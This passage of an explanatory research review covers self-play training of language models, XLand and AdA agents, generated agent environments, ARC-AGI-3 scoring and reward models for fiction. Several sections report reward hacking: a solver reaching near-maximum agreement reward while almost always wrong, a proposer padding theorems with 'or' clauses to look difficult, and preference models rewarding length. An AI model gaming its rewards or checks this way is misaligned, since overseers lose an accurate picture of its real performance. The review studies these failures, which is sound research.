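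In tests by Yue and colleagues, training with ordinary verifiable rewards also narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, but in the later rounds of R-Zero, accuracy fell as well. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in a different method that also trains on answers the model supplies itself. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics tests rose from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, and further rounds added little or lowered it.

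### Sixteen identical wrong answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) examined how such a system fails. They used a version of Absolute Zero's first type of problem, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model has to predict the output of a Python program. In some runs, the solver was rewarded for matching the true output. In others, it was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 that matched it, including itself.

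Suppose ten of the 16 answers are 7, which is wrong, and six are 9, which is right. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and each right one gets 6/16, or 0.375. The mean reward is about 0.53, so the wrong answers have an advantage of about +0.09 and the right ones about −0.16, and training makes 7 more likely. Eventually all 16 answers may be 7, and each then gets a reward of 16/16. Every advantage is then zero, so this problem provides no training signal to change the answer.

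The researchers also ran the system with and without a filter on the training pool. The filter accepted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without it, the system accepted anything in a readable format. They repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operations, where every program outputs a whole number and gives the same output each time it runs. The table gives the share of correct answers on separate test problems. Ranges cover runs that based the proposer's reward on either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

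| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| True output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

In Python, even the model that learned only from agreement improved from 0.14 to 0.67 with the filter, but accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward without it. In the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the solver was earning almost the maximum reward within about 200 training steps while getting almost every answer wrong.

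Agreement between answers probably works as a reward on filtered programs because right answers to a clear question match, while mistakes tend to differ. This doesn't hold for programs with no definite output, and Pu and colleagues found that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems. The reward therefore favours bad problems.

Scoring answers against the true output did not help in unfiltered Python, because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like the arbitrary order in which Python stores a set. The recorded output was only one of several the program could have produced. The solver couldn't predict which, so its reward depended mostly on luck.

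The tiny language rules out that kind of ambiguity. Without the filter, solvers scored on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy there, while those scored on agreement still got worse. So Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is enough without a filter holds for Python, but not for a language in which every problem has a definite answer.

Letting through even a small share of rejected programs can do damage that test accuracy doesn't show. The researchers tested this by letting through a fixed share in runs that rewarded agreement. With a 5% leak, test accuracy hardly changed, but the solver's agreement on its training problems already exceeded its true accuracy by 0.44, compared with 0.16 without a leak. Accuracy was still 0.65 with a 20% leak, then dropped to 0.004 with a 40% leak. Even then, an average over a wider mix of tests stayed slightly above its starting value,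 so that average alone would not have revealed the collapse.

Even with the filter, the model eventually stopped improving. In a filtered run scored on true outputs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems until it stopped at about step 440. In the strictest filtered run scored on agreement, fewer than 1% of the proposer's late problems entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this shortage to the narrow range of difficulty that suits the solver, and letting in more faulty programs did not ease it. The solver may learn nothing from a problem even when the filter guarantees that it has a right answer.

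### A guide for proofs

These two requirements are especially easy to tell apart in formal mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a proposer can state any theorem without supplying a proof, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that the proposer then learns to earn the reward for difficulty by stating needlessly complicated theorems. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, a guide that judges whether a problem is worth attempting.

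The researchers started with 3,323 theorems that they wanted to prove. In each round, the proposer takes every theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts both the original and the new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The proposer's reward is

reward = difficulty score × guide score

The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, except that it is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. For example, if two of the eight attempts succeed and the problem isn't among the easiest, the difficulty score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the guide then scores the problem 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the guide scores it 0, the reward is 0 regardless of difficulty. The program then rescales the rewards within each batch.

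The guide rates how useful the new theorem would be for proving the original, whether it contains unnecessary assumptions, and how complicated its conclusion is. A theorem with a very complicated conclusion gets zero whatever its other ratings. The guide is a copy of the starting model and doesn't learn during the run. The researchers noted faults in the proposer's theorems during a long trial run, then wrote the guide's instructions to penalize those faults.

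The guide scores only the proposer, so its mistakes can waste training time but can't cause a false proof to be accepted. This is safer than having a judge model grade the solver's answers, because training would then directly reward the solver for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

All three roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs. After 6.3 million attempts, the solver had proved more of the 3,323 theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model proved with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the solver, because the larger model made only about 13,000 attempts and did no further training. The solver trained on these theorems for about 200 rounds, and its total includes every theorem it proved at any point.

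Comparing the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is fairer. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved so far:

share proved after C attempts = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M sets its midpoint and B sets its steepness. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher with self-play. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million attempts, and self-play proved almost 10% of these after 8 million. This comparison overstates self-play's advantage a little, because the researchers selected the theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to prove and gave self-play more attempts. But it shows that self-set problems can lead a model to proofs for which it previously earned no reward.

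Without the guide, the proposer eventually wrote theorems whose conclusions joined many claims with "or". More than 80% of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their average length grew to nearly ten times that of the originals. To prove "A or B or C", a solver needs to prove only one of the three. A proposer can therefore make a problem difficult by hiding one provable claim among irrelevant ones, and the solver learns little from finding it. More of the proposer's problems were suitable for training than before, but the solver proved fewer of the original theorems.

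However, the guide's measured benefit was small. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Giving the proposer the original unproved theorems to work towards mattered more. Without the theorems or the guide, it still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The solver did better when the proposer saw the theorems but did not learn, until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote.

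The solver's training also affects the supply of useful problems. With one common reinforcement learning method, the solver's attempts at a given theorem soon became almost identical, so it proved the theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on its successful proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

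Lean was completely reliable in these experiments, but the proposer still drifted towards useless problems when nothing else guided it. An automatic check can keep false answers out of training, but someone or something else has to decide which problems are worth solving. Bailey and colleagues relied for this partly on the theorems they chose and partly on a judge model with instructions written by people. They measured success only on the theorems used in training, so their results don't show whether the solver became better at anything else.

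### New problems and useful problems

Other researchers have tried to keep the problems useful by making sure they are new. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's penalty for repetition can make a set of problems look more varied than it is. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can cycle back to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares only wording, so it can miss that a question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits comes down to the same pair of equations as one about vehicles and their wheels. During training, the penalty fell while both kinds of repetition it missed rose.

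Their system, R-Diverse, keeps a record of past questions. A coding model translates each question into a short program, replacing names such as "rabbits" with plain variables, and R-Diverse penalises a new question if its program resembles earlier ones. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training so that the solver doesn't get worse at them. After three rounds, R-Diverse raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average to 50.7%, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero. After five rounds it reached 52.6%, while R-Zero usually stops improving after about three. Most of R-Diverse's advantage comes from improving for more rounds, though five is a short run.

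Wang and colleagues measure novelty for a whole round at a time. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then measure how well it predicts the text of the next. The cost of a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the small model gave to the token that actually came next. The information gain is

gain = average cost of the new round − average cost of the previous round

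If the losses are 1.8 and 1.5, the gain is 0.3, so the new round contains patterns that the small model did not learn from the previous one. Training stops if the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

In the 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Over 15 rounds, accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined in all six methods tested. In each, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping training at that point raised the methods' average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, 0.8 points below the average reached by choosing the best saved version by its test scores. The stopping rule is useful because it needs no test problems with known answers.

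Wang and colleagues' full method also gives more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers. It averaged 53.6% on the seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.6% for R-Diverse. Stopping early accounted for more of the improvement than the weighting did, so the measure was better at detecting when training had stopped being useful than at keeping it useful for longer.

Neither kind of novelty measures whether a problem is worth solving. A convoluted theorem full of irrelevant claims would be hard for the small model to predict when it first appeared, and so would a new kind of mistake. R-Diverse might also accept both because they are new. These methods address repetition, which is one cause of failure, but the solver still learns from its own most common answer, which is R-Zero's other weakness.

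Outside problems helped even after the model's own problems had stopped adding anything new. Wang and colleagues added unfamiliar problems similar to those the solver had been getting wrong, and the average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points. Yu and colleagues found that outside examples also make a proposer's questions more varied. They measured variety with a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. Without examples, the most varied of four models scored 12.0 on a set of 1,000 questions. Prompts that drew on a whole collection of 175 existing tasks raised the score to 29.1, higher than the collection's own 20.0.

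Yu and colleagues also point out that most self-play research on language models has used problems whose answers a program can check. In creative writing, no one can count how many of the solver's eight attempts succeeded, so the proposer gets no signal about whether a task is too easy or too hard.

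## Does training in many different environments produce general ability?

The 2023 proposal is to have a system learn a hundred games, then score its first try at a new one. This requires a very large supply of different games and a way to turn the scores into a measure of general ability. Researchers had already been working on both problems for years.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, replaced the hundred games with every environment that a computer could simulate. They define an agent's intelligence as

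Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so a complicated environment has a large K. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

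The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A narrow maximiser does badly on this measure because it earns high reward in only a few environments.

Nobody can calculate the total, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, but some never stop running, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". More computing brings an estimate closer to the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

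The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects this justification. A rule for choosing between explanations doesn't obviously determine how much each environment should count. A card game takes a far shorter program to describe than a hospital does, so it counts for vastly more, although most people would care more about the hospital.

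In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's built-in knowledge, how much it has practised, and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised. Chollet thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure because developers can give a system unlimited practice and get high skill at any number of tasks without any ability to generalise.

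Suppose two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and both win 80% of their matches at a new game, but one has practised on a hundred games and the other on a million. The 2023 proposal would score them equally, but Chollet would call the one that practised on fewer games more intelligent. He also gave up trying to cover every possible environment, and argued that researchers should compare AI with people on tasks that draw on similar starting knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that his tests rely on one class of abstract puzzle, so they may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

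### XLand's generated games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, DeepMind's simulated three-dimensional world for games. A program generates both the landscape and the rules of each game.

The program lays tiles on a grid to make floors at different heights, joined by ramps. It then puts in up to three players and a set of movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds. A nine-by-nine grid alone allows more than 10^16 layouts.

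The program builds goals from simple relations, such as holding an object, seeing a player, or being near or on something. It joins relations with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or" to make a goal. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to put the black pyramid on the orange floor. A game lasts 900 steps, and the player earns a point for each step at which it satisfies every relation in at least one option. A player that first meets its goal after 300 steps and keeps meeting it until the end scores 600. Hide and seek needs only two goals, seeing the opponent and staying out of the opponent's sight. The same few relations can produce more than 10^37 different two-player games.

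Most games chosen at random are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. So before training on a game, the program had the agent and a player that moved at random each play it ten times. It accepted the game only if the agent rarely scored highly but nearly always did better than the random player, and the random player did badly.

Suppose a high score means more than 450 points, and the agent has to beat the random player by more than 2. A game in which the agent scores between 40 and 200 and the random player scores 0 would pass. A game would fail if the agent always scores 0 or usually scores 600. DeepMind trained several agents at once with different thresholds and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. When games were not selected this way, the score that the agent reached or exceeded on 90% of games fell by about 65%.

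Training ran through five generations of agents, and each after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. In the first two generations, agents earned points for repeatedly reaching a goal and then undoing it, which taught them to explore.

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks held out of training. It scored at least one point in 95% of them, and they found that the rest were impossible even for a person. But one point out of 900 is a low threshold. The agent's median score was 112% of what the best mixture of reference agents scored, though nobody knows the best possible score for most of these tasks.

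The researchers also wrote 42 games by hand, including a version of Capture the Flag, and the agent averaged 585 points out of 900 on them. In one, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may simply throw things when it is stuck, although the result looks like tool use.

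The clearest sign of general ability came from further training. After about 30 minutes of extra training on each of several handwritten games, the agent's average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. A new agent given the same training reached only 9%. Practice on many games had therefore made the agent much quicker to learn others. It is less clear whether Chollet would call this efficient, since the agent had already played about 700,000 games.

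### Learning a new game in minutes

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could learn a new task without any further training. The Adaptive Agents Team added rules to XLand that change the objects (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The program often hides part or all of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects to bring together.

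In training, AdA had up to six trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset after every trial, but the agent kept its memory. Suppose an agent could use a poor solution worth 5 points a trial, or spend its first trial experimenting and then earn 20 points in each of the other five. Over six trials, the poor solution earns 30 points and experimenting earns 100. Training on many such tasks therefore makes experimenting more likely. By the end, the network's fixed parameters contain a method of learning, and the agent's memory holds what it discovers about a particular task. Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning.

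Networks that could look back at separate past moments adapted to these tasks, but a standard recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into one running summary, could not. Larger networks, longer memories and a richer set of training tasks all improved the results. On tasks designed by hand that it had never seen, AdA improved over a few minutes about as quickly as trained human players.

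Both agents were general only within XLand. Every task used the same controls, physics and small set of shapes, and the program wrote every goal in the same artificial language. The agents took in a camera view and a coded goal and produced movements, so they had no way to receive a question from a law exam. Even the games that were new to them came from the same generator as the games they had trained on.

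Even within XLand, the first agent failed when a game broke a regularity that had held throughout training. The training worlds never contained a pit that a player could not climb out of, and when the researchers built one, the agent fell in and stayed there. It also failed at games that needed several ramps, and at one where it had to lead another player, who was following it, to a particular floor. This fits Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, since even an environment with 10^37 games did not produce general intelligence. But like AlphaZero, the agents began with random parameters, so their failures are weaker evidence about language models.

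### What makes a system open-ended?

AdA's progress also slowed after about a month of training, because it was running out of new things to learn from XLand and its network was too small to learn much more. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) uses AdA as an example in defining a system that would not run out. The paper applies the term "open-ended" to a system that keeps producing things, such as inventions, proofs or new versions of a game-playing program, rather than to a task.

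Their definition involves an observer who watches these products appear and tries to predict later ones. Let error(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

novelty: for any t and any T after t, some later T′ has error(t, T′) > error(t, T)

learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, error(t′, T) < error(t, T)

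Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always meet a later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier products always improves the observer's predictions. For example, an observer who has seen ten aircraft designs might predict the 20th with an error of 3 and the 30th with an error of 5. If seeing nine more designs cuts the error on the 20th to 1, the designs are both novel and learnable so far.

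A television showing random static fails the test. An observer soon learns all they can about static, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the observer sees new things, but the old channels don't help them predict the next one. Whether something passes also depends on the observer. The aircraft designs would be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which couldn't learn from them, or for an alien who already knew all about aircraft.

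AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the world's best Go players. It counts as open-ended to human observers because its successive versions played moves that professionals did not expect, and people improved by studying them. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so an open-ended system can still be a narrow maximiser. AdA was broader and stayed open-ended for about a month. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text isn't open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the collection would find nothing new in the model's output.

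Hughes and colleagues then claim that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. By their definition, such a system would do a wide range of tasks better than any human, so it would have to discover things people don't know. A fixed collection of text rarely records how discoveries happen, including the failed guesses, so a model can't easily learn to make discoveries by imitating it. The system would have to propose ideas, test them against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do. Hughes and colleagues suggest combining open-ended training with language models, which have already learned a lot about what people find interesting.

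Hughes and colleagues' argument about text doesn't show that open-endedness is an essential property of superhuman intelligence. They accept that a sufficient collection of text could exist in principle, and say only that nobody is likely to assemble one efficiently in advance. That would make open-ended training the quickest route to superhuman intelligence, but not a necessary one.

Another difficulty is that the definition depends on the observer. If a system's discoveries became too advanced for people to follow, they would no longer be learnable, so the system would stop being open-ended for human observers even though it would be no less intelligent. Hughes and colleagues recognise that a superhuman system might still judge itself open-ended, but people would then have no way to check.

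The definition also requires endless novelty, which no finite experiment can confirm. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a time limit, as they did for AdA, but many systems then qualify for as long as they are improving. A system can also keep producing things that are new and learnable but have no value. Hughes and colleagues mention obscure theorems and useless proteins, and the proposer that Bailey and colleagues trained drifted towards pointless theorems without guidance.

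### Generated workplaces for language models

A language model starts with much of the breadth that XLand's agents lacked, and it can act in any environment that it can read about and control through text. Developers now want models that work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. To train such agents, several groups have had language models write the environments.

In *Agent-World*, the largest of these projects, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China and ByteDance built 1,978 environments. Each environment has a database and a set of tools that read or change it. A travel environment might have a table of flights, with one tool to search it and another to make a booking. The environments' themes came from descriptions of real software services, and an agent searched the web for data to fill each database. A language model then wrote the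 tools and tests for them. The system kept a tool only if it passed more than half of its tests, a fairly loose standard.

The system makes many of its tasks by working backwards from a result. It picks a sequence of tools, favouring ones that need the previous tool's output, then runs the sequence and records the result. A language model then writes a request that would lead to this result, without mentioning the tools. For other tasks, the model writes a request, a program that solves it and a program that checks the answer. The system keeps either kind of task only if a test agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts.

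Some tasks come with a program that checks them automatically. For the tasks made from tool sequences, a judge model compares the answer with a rubric, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the answer meets every criterion.

Dong and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a ByteDance model, then learned by reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model scored on tests that other groups wrote. It also includes scores for a model that Wang, Xu and colleagues trained with 1,000 generated environments (*Agent World Model*, 2026). Dong and colleagues ran all the tests.

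| Test | Qwen3-8B (%) | Trained by Wang, Xu and colleagues (%) | Trained by Dong and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a database | 4.8 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Searching the web | 7.0 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.4 | 34.9 | 44.5 |
| Airline customer service | 26.5 | 23.5 | 40.0 |
| Telephone customer service | 18.0 | 38.5 | 50.9 |
| Operating a web browser | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
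| Simple tool use, prepared questions | 90.2 | 90.2 | 83.3 |

Dong and colleagues' model improved greatly on most of these tests but got worse at simple tool use. The paper also reports gains in programming and no loss in mathematics. Its results contradict the abstract's claim that the models consistently beat strong proprietary ones. On the collection of tests that includes the database and browser tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 13.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 53.1%.

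Wang, Xu and colleagues report that training only in generated environments carried over strongly to three benchmarks it was not designed for. In the table, however, their model improved mainly at telephone customer service and did about as well as the untrained model on most other tests. Training in many environments therefore doesn't guarantee broad gains. But the comparison comes from a rival group, and Dong and colleagues' model was also trained to imitate another model's attempts.

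### More environments or more training?

When Dong and colleagues increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, the average score on the database, web search, multi-turn and airline tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score rose most steeply between 10 and 500 environments, and more slowly after that.

Part of the rise probably didn't come from adding environments. The starting score of 18.4% is exactly the average of the four scores in the table for the original Qwen3-8B, which had not imitated the other model's attempts, so the comparison with zero environments probably includes the effect of that imitation. The improvement from 10 environments to 500 is better evidence, but Dong and colleagues don't say whether the models trained for equally long at each point. If the model with 500 environments also saw more tasks, some of its advantage may come from extra practice. The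 database test is also small. Most of the published scores on it are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that it has 21 tasks. In that case, a rise from 4.8% to 19.1% would mean solving four tasks instead of one.

They also had an agent find the environments where the trained model did worst and write new tasks for them. Two rounds of training on these tasks raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 52.4% to 55.8% on the collection that includes the web search test. Another group's model improved by a similar amount after the same training. Neither experiment included a model trained for just as long on the old tasks, so the gains could again come from the additional training.

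A fair comparison would keep the amount of training constant and change only the variety. In the GameSmith experiment, which did this for imitation, a model learned more from the same number of recorded games when they came from more families. The choice of tasks can also matter as much as their number, since XLand's agent did far worse when it trained on games picked at random from the same enormous supply. Variety does seem to help, but there is still little evidence that it helps more than extra practice in reinforcement learning with language models.

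### ARC-AGI-3

The closest thing to a public game 101 is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It consists of unfamiliar visual games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the objects do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to the foundation's report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the games require exploration, planning and memory, and the designers wanted them to be easy for people and hard for AI.

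*VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing these games, explains the scoring. An AI that finishes a level in as many actions as a person playing for the first time gets full credit. It gets up to 115% if it needs fewer actions, less than full credit if it needs more, and nothing if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, an AI that finishes only the first two can score at most 3/6, or 50%, however few actions it uses.

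People can solve all of the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score was about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra had scored 62.7%. It also published a score of 99.9% for the model that day.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model what is on the screen and sends its actions back to the game. ARC Prize obtained the 62.7% with its standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model, and it uses this score to compare models. The 99.9% came from a harness that allows features provided by the model's developer. Here, those were OpenAI's features for managing context, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at once.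 A long game can produce more than fits in the context, so the model needs a way to retain what it has learned.

The 99.9% score is for Astra together with OpenAI's software, so it isn't comparable with other models' scores on the standard harness, though using such software is no more cheating than taking notes. The 37-point difference suggests that much of what Astra lacked on the standard harness was a good way to keep track of a long game. It doesn't represent progress over time, because the model was the same in both tests.

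Neither score measures intelligence as Chollet defines it. The scoring compares how many actions Astra and a person take in a new game, but doesn't account for how much Astra practised beforehand. OpenAI may have trained it on thousands of similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that developers can end up fitting their models to a benchmark as their training data increasingly targets it, and reports that this happened with earlier versions of the benchmark. Keeping the test games unpublished prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar games.

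Like Astra's results in mathematics, the scores also don't show how much of the ability came from the choice of training tasks. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. Every level ends when a program detects that the player has reached the goal, so a perfect score wouldn't show how well the same system does when no program can tell whether it has succeeded.

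## Can a story be scored well enough to train on?

Only a human reader can tell whether a novel has succeeded, and a 100,000-word novel takes 6.7 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If a model wrote eight drafts at each of 1,000 training steps, reading them all once would take about 53,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work. Hiring more readers would help only up to a point, because each step's drafts must be scored before the next step can begin. Eight people reading one draft each would need most of a working day per step, or about four years for the whole run, and none of them could compare drafts because each would have read only one.

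Short stories take much less time to read. A 550-word story takes a little over two minutes, so reading 8,000 would take about 290 hours. A laboratory could pay for that once, but developing a method takes many runs. Researchers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and have a model supply the rest. A preference model, like the reward models that companies used to tune chatbots, predicts which story people would like. A judge model can instead follow a rubric, a written list of criteria. Either kind can score drafts one at a time or compare them in pairs.

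### Predicting readers' votes

On Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these votes into pairs of stories with a known winner. Stories posted early have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner was posted later and led by at least a quarter of its own votes. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

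One standard type of preference model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each story a number r. It predicts a reader's choice from the difference between two stories' numbers:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the model to reduce its error, which is −log of the chance it gave to the actual winner. If the model scores the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.2, it gives the winner a 73% chance and the error is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it gives the winner a 27% chance and the error is 1.31. After training, the model can score a story that nobody has read, and that score can serve as a reward.

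The best model of this type agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed on 73%, and small open models agreed on 56% to 60%, not much better than guessing. Trained judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing agreed on 72%, less than those that simply chose.

Selecting pairs carefully mattered more than having many of them. A small preference model trained on about a million pairs, without the correction for length, levelled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story. A writing model trained with that preference model as its reward would learn to write longer stories.

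The votes also reflect a particular taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while many losing ones felt dry or confusing. Grammatical errors and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losers. Training on these votes would therefore reward twists and jokes more reliably than a consistent plot.

The researchers also had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the stories that their preference model ranked best and worst. They report that people consistently agreed with the preference model. This test is easier than scoring stories for training, because the best and worst of 64 stories probably differ a lot, whereas a training reward has to distinguish between eight drafts by the same writer.

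### How often do readers agree with one another?

An agreement of 78% is low compared with a proof checker, but people sometimes disagree about stories too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured how often readers agreed in a blind comparison of human and AI writing. Three AI models and writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of a famous author. Then 28 readers with the same graduate training and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better one.

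The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among the trained readers and from 0.08 to 0.26 among general readers. If both options are equally popular, two people who choose at random agree on half the pairs. On that assumption, the trained readers agreed on roughly 70% to 84% of pairs and general readers on 54% to 63%, so one general reader's choice barely helps predict another's.

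The preference model's 78% isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on different stories and against vote totals, which average many readers' tastes. Still, a judge model that agreed with an expert on three out of four pairs would do about as well as a second expert.

The two groups of readers also disagreed. When the AI models worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, meaning they chose the AI's excerpt about a quarter of the time. General readers chose the AI's excerpt slightly more often than the human's. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes the same split in earlier studies, where experts favoured human stories and lay readers often preferred AI writing, in one case to Shakespeare. A reward based on general readers' preferences could therefore push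 a model towards prose that experts dislike.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The experts now chose the AI's excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% for similarity to the author's style. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. The researchers found that the extra training removed habits, such as heavy use of clichés, that had counted against the AI with the experts.

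These results show that a language model from 2024 could write 450 words that experts liked at least as much as a trained writer's. The human writers were imitating someone else's style, though, which may not bring out their best work. The model was also trained by imitation, with no judge or reward, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning can improve fiction.

### Rubrics, and how models exploit them

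Unlike a preference model, which gives a score without a reason, a rubric lists the reasons in advance. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of explicit, organised criteria that a judge can apply separately and check independently. In the finest-grained type, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. This works for checking instructions such as "mention the cloak", but the answer to "does the story evoke a genuine emotional response?" is still a matter of opinion, however clear the question is.

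Judge models apply even straightforward criteria imperfectly. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists the known faults. A judge may favour whichever option comes first, give different answers to the same question, or let its assessment of one quality affect its score for another. It may also guess when it lacks the information to decide. The paper's software shuffles the options, asks about each criterion separately and lets the judge decline to answer.

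In one test by Rao and Callison-Burch, two judge models decided whether research reports met a long list of criteria. The judges agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but only about 14% to 15% of those that asked for lists or depth of coverage. The researchers did not test fiction, but most criteria for a good story look more like critical analysis than a list.

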